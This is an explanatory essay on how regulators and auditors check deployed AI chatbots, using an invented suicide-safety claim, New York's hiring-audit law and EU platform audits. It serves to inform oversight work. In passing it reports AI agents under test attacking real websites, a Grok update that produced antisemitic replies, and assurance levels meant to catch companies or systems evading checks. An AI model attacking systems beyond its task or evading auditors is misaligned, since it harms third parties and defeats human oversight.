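# What oversight bodies need in order to assess how deployed AI models behave

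## What it means to oversee a deployed AI model

Overseeing a deployed AI model means checking, from outside the company that built it, how the model behaves once people use it. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and produce more text. Companies offer them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user). An oversight body is any organisation outside the developer's control that does this checking. Outsiders have long done similar work on company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than these, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), in which more than forty researchers propose how private auditors could examine the leading developers.

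Part of the gap exists because the bodies that do this work are young. The rest exists because they have no full standard to check a language model against, and it is doubtful that anybody could write one. An accountant, by contrast, can check a company's books against accounting rules, and a product laboratory can check a toaster against a safety standard.

### Why there is no complete specification

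Conventional software is built to meet requirements. If an employer wants payroll software to deduct tax at a certain rate, a programmer writes that rule into the code, and a tester enters a salary and checks the result. A language model contains no such rules for a tester to read. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts through training. Developers also sell these models as general-purpose. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes the EU's AI Act, which describes them as generating content flexibly, so that they "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". Because users can type anything, nobody can list all the inputs in advance or specify the correct output for each one.

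Developers publish documents about the behaviour they want, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own providers' documents. These documents are the closest thing to a specification that exists, and they are useful because a provider can hardly object to a standard it wrote. But they are written at the level of principles. For example, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from OpenAI, mentions a goal in the company's Model Spec that the model should pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. That leaves open which messages count as indirect signals and how the model should reply to each. Experts don't always agree on such questions. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether responses in mental-health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Anyone who wants to score a model against such a principle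 therefore has to write part of the specification first and justify those choices.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Operators can turn the randomness off by setting a value called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time.

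An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, for which its researchers gave an openly available model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 as "New York City".

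The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities of tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the answer. When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions matched. The fix is slower (42 seconds instead of 26 in a small trial), and nearly all commercial services run without it.

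A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an overseer's useful claims about its behaviour are nearly always about how often it does something. If a model gives an unsafe reply to a question less than 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question once will miss that reply more than 99% of the time.

### The model, the deployed system and the conditions of use

The model itself is the trained set of parameters, but users almost always interact with it as part of a deployed system. That system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), filters that screen inputs or outputs, tools such as web search, and product settings. How the system behaves also depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and how long the conversation has already run.

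A provider can change how a deployed model behaves without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such case. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating users' complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The change did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

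Three per cent on one evaluation is modest, but prompts can matter much more than that. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update had introduced outdated instructions, including one to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. This is the company's own account, and blaming a single update is convenient for xAI. But if it is right, a regulator who had tested the underlying model flawlessly the week before would still have had no warning.

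The conditions of use also matter. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested each chatbot on 30 combinations of five user vulnerabilities and six intents, using AI models both to conduct the audit and to judge it. The amount of concerning behaviour depended on the user's profile and intent, and the pattern differed between chatbots, so a single average score hides which combinations a particular chatbot handles badly.

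Some features of a deployed system operate only under particular conditions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on in later ones. A tester using a new account with no earlier conversations would not see the feature work. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations, but it had also retrained the model, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

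These are reasons to test the deployed system under realistic conditions, but the results of such tests are noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, introduces more sources of variance. "It's a mess," she says. Testing the model alone gives a cleaner measurement, but it doesn't measure the product people use.

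### Audits, evaluations and assurance

Overseers mainly use process audits and behavioural evaluations. A process audit checks people's decisions, procedures and documents against a standard or a law. The auditor might ask whether the company tested a new system prompt before release, who approved it, and how staff handled the complaints that followed. A behavioural evaluation gives a model inputs or tasks and measures what it does.

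Either can contribute to assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, provided by someone other than the party making the claim. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* notes that the term comes from accountancy. The government's definition covers communicating results as well as measuring and evaluating. Communication matters because a finding can't give other people confidence if it isn't shared with them.

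Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much auditors verify for themselves and how much they take on the company's word. They add that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because providers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change their habits.

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to anything that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it, and keep "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit, as they use the term, may involve both. Journalists often treat "auditor" and "evaluator" as the same job. When a company announces an independent audit, readers may need to check whether anyone ran the system.

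### Who does the checking

Regulators hold legal authority over companies. For example, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Public testing institutes are government bodies with technical skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Independent auditors work outside government. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own and how they behave while doing it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, but it uses their unreleased models and free computing. NPR quotes METR's admission that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with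 the companies.

Calls for outside testing go back most of a decade, but demand rose sharply in 2026. AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, most notoriously in a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Company heads then pledged to let outsiders in. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that on September 12 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators inside the leading developers with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups, citing its commitments under a voluntary White House accord among its reasons, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement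 with four firms*. California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Testing methods have not kept up with this demand, and Krywko points out that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

### A running case: the chatbot and the regulator

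In this invented example, a provider runs a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million weekly users. It tells a national regulator that the chatbot gives an unsafe answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts. The regulator wants to know whether this is true of the chatbot as people use it now, and how sure anyone can be.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the invented provider's users would be 15,000 people a week. If each had one such conversation, the provider could give up to 14 of them an unsafe answer every week and still be telling the truth. Including people who disclose suicidal thoughts without any sign of a plan or intent would raise both numbers.

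At the start, the provider holds nearly all the evidence. It has the conversation logs, a classifier that flags possible disclosures in them, results from its test set of difficult conversations, a history of changes to the system prompt and filters, and an internal definition of "unsafe". The regulator has the provider's letter and published policies, a few complaints from users and their families, and an account of the kind anyone can open.

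Even if the provider handed over its test results, they would not show whether its claim about its users is true. On a set of more than 1,000 challenging self-harm and suicide conversations, OpenAI scored its updated model at 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted. The remaining 9% is ninety times the rate in the invented claim, but OpenAI deliberately chose examples likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The invented provider could do badly on a test like that and still be right about its users, or do very well on an easy test and be wrong about them.

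The logs are more relevant to the question, but the provider counts only the disclosures that its classifier catches. The calculation leaves out any conversation that the classifier misses, and if the filters rely on the same classifier, those may well be the conversations that the chatbot handles worst. Some disclosures are hard for anyone to spot. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built mental-health chatbot, mentions a user who discussed a private code in which shapes and symbols referred to things like suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours to levels of risk. The audit put that system's end-to-end false-negative rate at 0.50%, or 1 in 200. A missed warning sign is not the same as an unsafe answer, so the figure does not refute a claim of 1 in 1,000 for another chatbot, but it makes the claim look ambitious.

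Clinicians can also disagree about which answers are "unsafe". If they disagree about roughly a quarter of the responses they review, a rate of one in a thousand can pass or fail depending on which clinicians are chosen. Disagreement is probably lower on routine replies than on the serious situations OpenAI used. So before the regulator asks for any data, it writes back to ask what the provider counts as a disclosure and as an unsafe answer, and which version of the chatbot and which weeks the figure covers.

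## What process audits can show and what only testing can show

Suppose the provider answers the regulator's letter. It explains that it counts a disclosure whenever a user says or clearly implies that they are thinking about suicide, and that it counts an answer as unsafe if the chatbot describes methods, encourages the user or ignores the disclosure. It adds that the figure covers the version that ran in September. The regulator can send auditors to examine how the provider's staff produced the figure and how they manage the chatbot, or it can have evaluators hold conversations with the chatbot and count the unsafe answers.

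### A process audit, step by step

An auditor first settles the criteria, which are the requirements the company has to meet. They may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy. One criterion for the chatbot might be that a clinician approves every change to the system prompt or filters that affects conversations about self-harm. Laws are rarely that specific, so someone has to turn them into specific criteria, and if the auditor leaves this to the company, the company sets the standard it is audited against.

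The auditor then requests documents, such as the policy, the log of changes, test reports and complaints. Next, the auditor interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice and compares their answers with the documents. After that, the auditor checks a sample of decisions. If the provider changed the prompt or filters 140 times in a year, the auditor might pick 25 of those changes at random and ask for the approval and test results behind each. The auditor has to draw the sample from the full log, because a provider choosing its own examples would pick the ones with the best records.

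*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists some further techniques allowed by ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Auditors can watch staff carry out a procedure, ask third parties to confirm a fact, or repeat a procedure themselves. These techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless somebody changes it.

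Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, which is usually positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can also decline to give one.

A positive opinion on the chatbot would be evidence that staff followed the rules in the cases the auditor examined, and probably in most of the others. If 14 of the 140 changes had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all 14 about 5% of the time. The opinion would not show whether the rules work, because a clinician can approve a change in good faith that makes the chatbot worse.

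### A behavioural evaluation, step by step

A behavioural evaluation starts from a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "our chatbot mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with users in distress", rather than a vague one like "our chatbot handles distress responsibly". The evaluators then define the test population, which is the range of conversations the result should represent. For the chatbot, this would include conversations with teenagers and adults, blunt statements and faint hints of distress, and disclosures made in the first message or an hour into a chat about something else.

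The evaluators then put each conversation to the deployed chatbot several times, because its answers vary, and record the version and settings. Clinicians or an automated judge score the answers against the definition of "unsafe", and the evaluators use the scores to estimate the rate of unsafe answers, with a margin of error. The margin matters a great deal when failures are rare, because even 500 independent test conversations without an unsafe answer would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 1,000.

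Solarova and colleagues outline an evaluation of this kind for social media, where EU law bans platforms from using profiling to target adverts at users they know to be minors. The evaluators would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, and give them interests such as gaming or fitness. Software would operate the accounts for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The evaluators would then count the adverts that matched each account's interests and compare the two age groups, which they could not do from policy documents.

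The design has a flaw, though. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts see significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults' accounts. A study with only a handful of accounts would rarely find a significant difference, so a weaker study is more likely to conclude that the platform profiles minors. A gaming advert might also match the video on the screen rather than a profile of the viewer. The number an evaluation produces depends on the test population and decision rule that people chose, so it is less objective than it looks.

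If the chatbot passed a well-designed evaluation, the regulator could say that this version, under the tested conditions, gave unsafe answers no more often than the estimate allows. The result would not cover conditions the evaluators left out. Solarova and colleagues concede that current tests cover a small part of what users do, that simulated users behave artificially, and that other researchers have had trouble replicating results. The regulator also would not learn whether the provider's staff read complaints or would notice if next week's update broke something.

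### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The provider's letter and published policies are likely to contain several claims that sound alike, and a regulator can easily accept evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has a policy for conversations about suicide | The approved text, with proof that it was in force in September | Whether staff follow it |
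| Staff followed the policy when they changed the chatbot | Changes that the auditor picks from the full log, with approvals and test results; interviews | Whether the changes made answers safer |
| The provider reported its own test results accurately | The raw outputs, and a repeat of some of the tests on the same version | Whether the tests were hard enough, or resembled real use |
| In test conversations, the chatbot gives an unsafe answer less than once in 1,000 | A behavioural evaluation of the deployed system, with clinicians checking the scores | Whether real users write like the test set |
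| In real conversations where users disclose suicidal thoughts, it gives an unsafe answer less than once in 1,000 | A random sample of real conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag, which clinicians then score; a check that the logs are complete | Whether later versions do as well |

Checking the provider's claim about real conversations requires both methods. Testers have to measure the answers in the logs, but the result is reliable only if the logs are complete and the sample is sound. A process audit is needed to establish that staff kept all the logs and left nothing out of the sample.

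### New York City's hiring law

New York City has one of the few AI audit laws with a record long enough to examine. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

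The bias audit measures outcomes. An independent auditor calculates the share of each sex, race or ethnicity category that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest such share to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city's job is closer to a process audit, because it checks that employers obtained a proper bias audit, published it and sent the notices.

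In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report, gives the main figures. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

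The 17 problems are only potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all the potential violations fully. Even so, two public bodies reviewed the same companies, and one found 1 problem while the other found 17. The problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and whether employers had published the results properly. A reviewer who only checks that a document is on a website will miss most of these problems. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither.

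The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline and trying to report a hiring tool. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached the department, a failure rate that nobody could have found by reading the city's procedures. Timko and Schmidt write that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but it received very few and had never looked into why.

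The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part, and it agreed to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools in future. The Comptroller used interviews, document reviews and test calls. Even if all 17 potential violations are real, no one involved has established whether any of the tools discriminated against anyone.

### The EU's platform audits

On paper, the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the Act. They must give the auditor all relevant data, including data on their algorithms. Most of these algorithms are recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. Auditing them involves much the same difficulty as auditing a chatbot, because both respond differently to each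 user and change often.

Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Solarova and colleagues compared four of them. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, another accounting firm, audited TikTok. One provision requires platforms to let users change how the recommender system works for them. At YouTube, EY changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after. At Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the option existed and that users could reach it easily. KPMG tried to find out whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period, but reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to tell.

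TikTok got a negative conclusion and the others got positive ones. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reach more negative conclusions than auditors who don't. Four reports from two firms are weak evidence for a pattern, and the confidential versions may describe more testing than the public ones. But the three approaches answer different questions, and a reader who compared only the conclusions would think TikTok had the worst controls.

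The audits of protections for minors were no more consistent. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or accuracy figure. The advertising ban applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to mean that the user had stated an age under 18, so a 13-year-old who enters 1990 as a birth year would count as an adult.

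In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), Daniel Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, traces such problems to the criteria. He explains that EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not interpret the law. EY therefore copied out each provision and used Meta's definitions of unclear terms where Meta had them. It also gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, on the grounds that the European Commission was investigating them and might find contrary evidence. An independent check would presumably have been most useful for those obligations.

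EY wrote in its YouTube report that it gave no form of assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag. The Commission's rules make such disclaimers easier, because they oblige auditors to run tests only where "reasonable doubts" remain after other checks. Holznagel thinks researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already supplied plenty of reasons for doubt.

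Some of the missing tests would have taken little effort. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but did not preserve that choice. Anybody with a phone could check this by choosing the option and coming back later. EY did not mention the problem in its reports. Other tests take more work but can expose errors that no document would reveal. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. In accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos. An auditor who had relied on TikTok's explanations would have used false information to assess the company.

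One auditor, FTI Consulting, did more when it audited X. It ran readability tests on the platform's terms and conditions and stated the score it expected. It also assessed obligations that the Commission was investigating, and reported seeing no evidence of robust risk assessments. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In the second round of audits, X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation. X may have improved, or the standard may have dropped, and a regulator can't tell which from the opinions alone.

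KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Across individual obligations, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. Nineteen of the 23 services still got a negative opinion overall. Negative opinions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% in the first round, depending on the provision.

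KPMG is one of the firms whose audits it describes, so it has a stake in showing that they lead to progress. But it reports that no service's internal controls were good enough for auditors to rely on alone when examining recommender systems, so they did at least some "substantive" testing, which in auditing means checking results directly. This is better than confirming that a procedure exists. However, the provisions require a platform to describe the main factors behind its recommendations and to offer users a choice. A platform can receive a positive opinion on them even if its feed harms people.

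An auditor could repeat all of this with the invented chatbot. The auditor could adopt the provider's definition of "unsafe", confirm that a filter for self-harm exists, interview the team that runs it, and decline to give an opinion on what the model says to users. The provider would then receive a clean audit report without the regulator learning anything more about the 1 in 1,000.

### Why testing the model is not enough either

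Brundage and colleagues give the strongest argument against regulators relying on model tests alone. A test can be accurate about the system tested and still mislead people about the company, because much of the risk lies outside that system. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

Evaluators may test the wrong system. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the flagship chatbot may behave better than the rest. Evaluators may also test the right model in the wrong configuration, if the test environment has different settings or the company later changes a filter or a prompt. Even in the right configuration, a model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still help with them when a user splits the task across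 several chats, or when other software connects it to tools and lets it work for hours.

The last error concerns security. A company can protect its public chatbot well but its model weights (the trained parameters) badly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that evaluators tested. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two leading developers have already lost AI research secrets to theft. Test conversations can't reveal a badly guarded server, so somebody has to examine the company's security and ask who is responsible for it.

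Another argument for process audits is that their findings stay accurate for longer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, as users discover new ways around its safeguards and developers release new versions (a major one appears roughly every 110 days). Committees, approval rules and lines of responsibility change more slowly, and auditors can examine them more cheaply and with less disruption. These are the researchers' judgements, and they did not measure how fast findings go out of date. A long-lasting finding about a committee is also of little use if the committee has no effect on the model.

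When a provider's process does affect how its model behaves, evidence about that process can let a regulator rely on a test result for longer. Suppose the regulator's evaluators find that the September version of the chatbot meets the 1-in-1,000 rate. From that result alone, the regulator can infer little about the October version. If auditors also find that the provider runs a demanding set of test conversations before every change, and that managers have blocked changes that failed, the regulator has some reason to expect the October version to behave similarly.

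Sound procedures make a model more likely to behave well, but they don't show that it does. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how a system's use or behaviour can change while the paperwork stays in order. A company approves a model for summarising documents, and staff later start using it to rank them. Or a supplier's update changes a model's behaviour, and nobody reviews it again because the original approval still stands. Erpenbach, who is writing for the boards of companies that use AI, still regards approvals and audit trails as the backbone of responsible use, but she also wants regular checks on what the system is now doing.

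Procedures can also fail when everyone follows them. Anthropic tested its word-limit instruction for Claude Code before release and still missed the drop in quality it caused. An auditor who checked only whether the company tests its prompts would have found no problem.

Brundage and colleagues would agree with much of this. They call isolated tests insufficient, but their own proposal includes testing at every level. The disagreement is about what to do first with limited staff, which depends on the claim being assessed. If a regulator is worried about stolen weights or a secret internal model, it should start by auditing the organisation. To check a claim about how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, it has to measure the answers, and the process audit supports that measurement.

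### How much an auditor takes on trust

Audits that use the same methods can deserve very different amounts of confidence. For example, an evaluator may test a model thoroughly but have only the company's word that customers use the same model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such assumptions explicit. Financial auditors already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and the levels adapt this idea to AI developers.

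| Level | What auditors check for themselves | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | How one system behaves in standard tests, and whether its documents have obvious gaps, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells them, including that staff do what the documents require |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | A repeat of some of the company's own tests, records of releases and incidents, interviews across departments, and whether the tested model is the deployed one, over several months | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
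| AAL-3 (high) | Any model, training run or decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | The computing hardware and tamper-evident records as well, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, the regulator's evaluators would test whichever version of the chatbot the provider supplied. At AAL-2, they would compare statistical patterns in its outputs with those of the public service to check that the two match. They would also rerun some of the provider's tests and ask staff how they had arrived at the figure. An auditor at this level can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but might not detect that a provider had deliberately deleted its worst conversations.

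Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the current minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

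The two upper levels depend on tools that do not yet work at the necessary scale. To rule out a secret training run, AAL-3 auditors would have to account for how a company uses its computing power, which is technically difficult. They would also want cryptographic evidence that a model came from the training the company describes. The organisational demands are just as far from current practice, because auditors would need access to everything for years and someone other than the company would have to pay them.

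AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that a well-funded company or state is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty. Inspectors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and rewards would encourage insiders to report hidden computing. They estimate that AAL-3 will be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment starts soon, but they mark both dates as uncertain.

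An assurance level describes how thoroughly auditors checked something, so a reader also needs to know what they checked. A provider could truthfully announce an AAL-2 audit that concentrated on cybersecurity and examined no conversations about suicide. The higher levels also deal largely with deception, but the invented provider's figure could be wrong without any deception, because its classifier may miss many disclosures. Auditors could discover this at AAL-2 if the regulator told them to score conversations that the classifier had not flagged.

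## Choosing who evaluates and giving them legal powers

To check the 1-in-1,000 claim, the regulator needs clinicians to score a random sample of the provider's real conversations. The regulator could use its own staff, or let the provider hire an auditor and then read the report. It could also choose the evaluator and either bill the provider or pay from a fund that no single company controls. In every case, the evaluator will need a legal right to the evidence, because a provider is unlikely to volunteer unfavorable evidence.

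### Public staff or private firms

Other industries differ in how much of their auditing public bodies do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine audit regimes, eight in the United States plus the EU's audits of online platforms. It divides an audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Cybersecurity audits at nuclear plants fall in between, because the plants' own staff help collect evidence but public bodies judge it.

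Stein and colleagues derive from these cases a three-step procedure for deciding who should do an audit. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt people outside the company, if nobody understands the risks well, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Critical audits should go to a public body or evaluators it appoints.

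The second step is to ask who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This matters most when audits are numerous and fairly routine. For example, no agency could test every radio device itself. The third step is to pick the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers. An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. Appointment by a public body gives the auditor a reason to do good work, although public tendering is slow.

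For AI, the procedure leads to a division of work between public bodies and private firms that depends partly on how much of the model an evaluator needs to see. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probabilities of different outputs, and white-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internals. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simpler black-box tests to private firms under public oversight.

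Their reasons are that tests for dangerous abilities can uncover ways to misuse the model, that the testing methods are not yet standard, and that a public body might be able to keep up with the few leading developers. Governance audits, by contrast, resemble work that private firms already do elsewhere, and their findings rarely contain anything dangerous. The split could change with time. In fields such as aviation and life sciences, public bodies learned enough from their access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

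### Problems with the three steps

Stein and colleagues compared the industries by scoring each regime on up to seven factors, including possible harm to outsiders, the cost of checking, and public interest in the risks. Each factor is scored 1 if it is low and 3 if it is high.

| Audit regime | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Life sciences (medical software) | 2.29 |
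| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Finance (risk of securities) | 1.50 |
| Accounting | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 |

The range of scores for AI starts just above finance and ends above nuclear cybersecurity, so a government can't use the scores to choose which industry to copy. The case for public testing depends on a judgement that AI's true score is near the top of its range. Some of the inputs are also rough: public interest is measured by the number of Google News results, and the figure for market concentration is based on an assumption that six firms share the AI market.

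A more serious problem is that the study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Finance fits that assumption poorly. It scored high on none of the factors, which would point towards efficient private auditors. But before the 2008 crash, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio. A government that copied the usual arrangement in finance would also have copied this weakness.

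The invented chatbot also shows that the access a test requires is a poor guide to how independent the tester should be. Evaluators can test its answers with black-box access, so the recommended split seems to point to a private firm. But Stein and colleagues' own first step allows company-chosen auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standard. Neither is true of conversations about suicide, where clinicians disagree about what a good answer looks like. The logs also contain very private information, so the first step points to a public body or an evaluator it appoints, even though the test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

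Public bodies also have weaknesses. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller found in the same bias audits. Public bodies can also come under political pressure. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that the White House's influence may extend to the US government's own testing body, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). According to the Associated Press, CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Brundage and colleagues want a large private AI auditing sector partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

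The most useful part of Stein and colleagues' work may be the division of an audit into three jobs, because a regulator can give them to different people. For the chatbot, the regulator could define "unsafe", draw the sample and make the final judgement. It could hire a private firm to recruit the clinicians and run the test conversations. The regulator would need far fewer staff than if it did everything itself, and the provider would not control the parts that most affect the result.

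### What the EU can demand

An oversight body may have the power to audit compliance without the power to test the model. The EU's AI Act provides for both. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a "systemic risk". The office can appoint independent experts to do this, and the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

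The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. According to Mills, it can also demand access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and providers must remove technical restrictions that would obstruct an evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU can also call on outside experts. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that it appointed 60 in June. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

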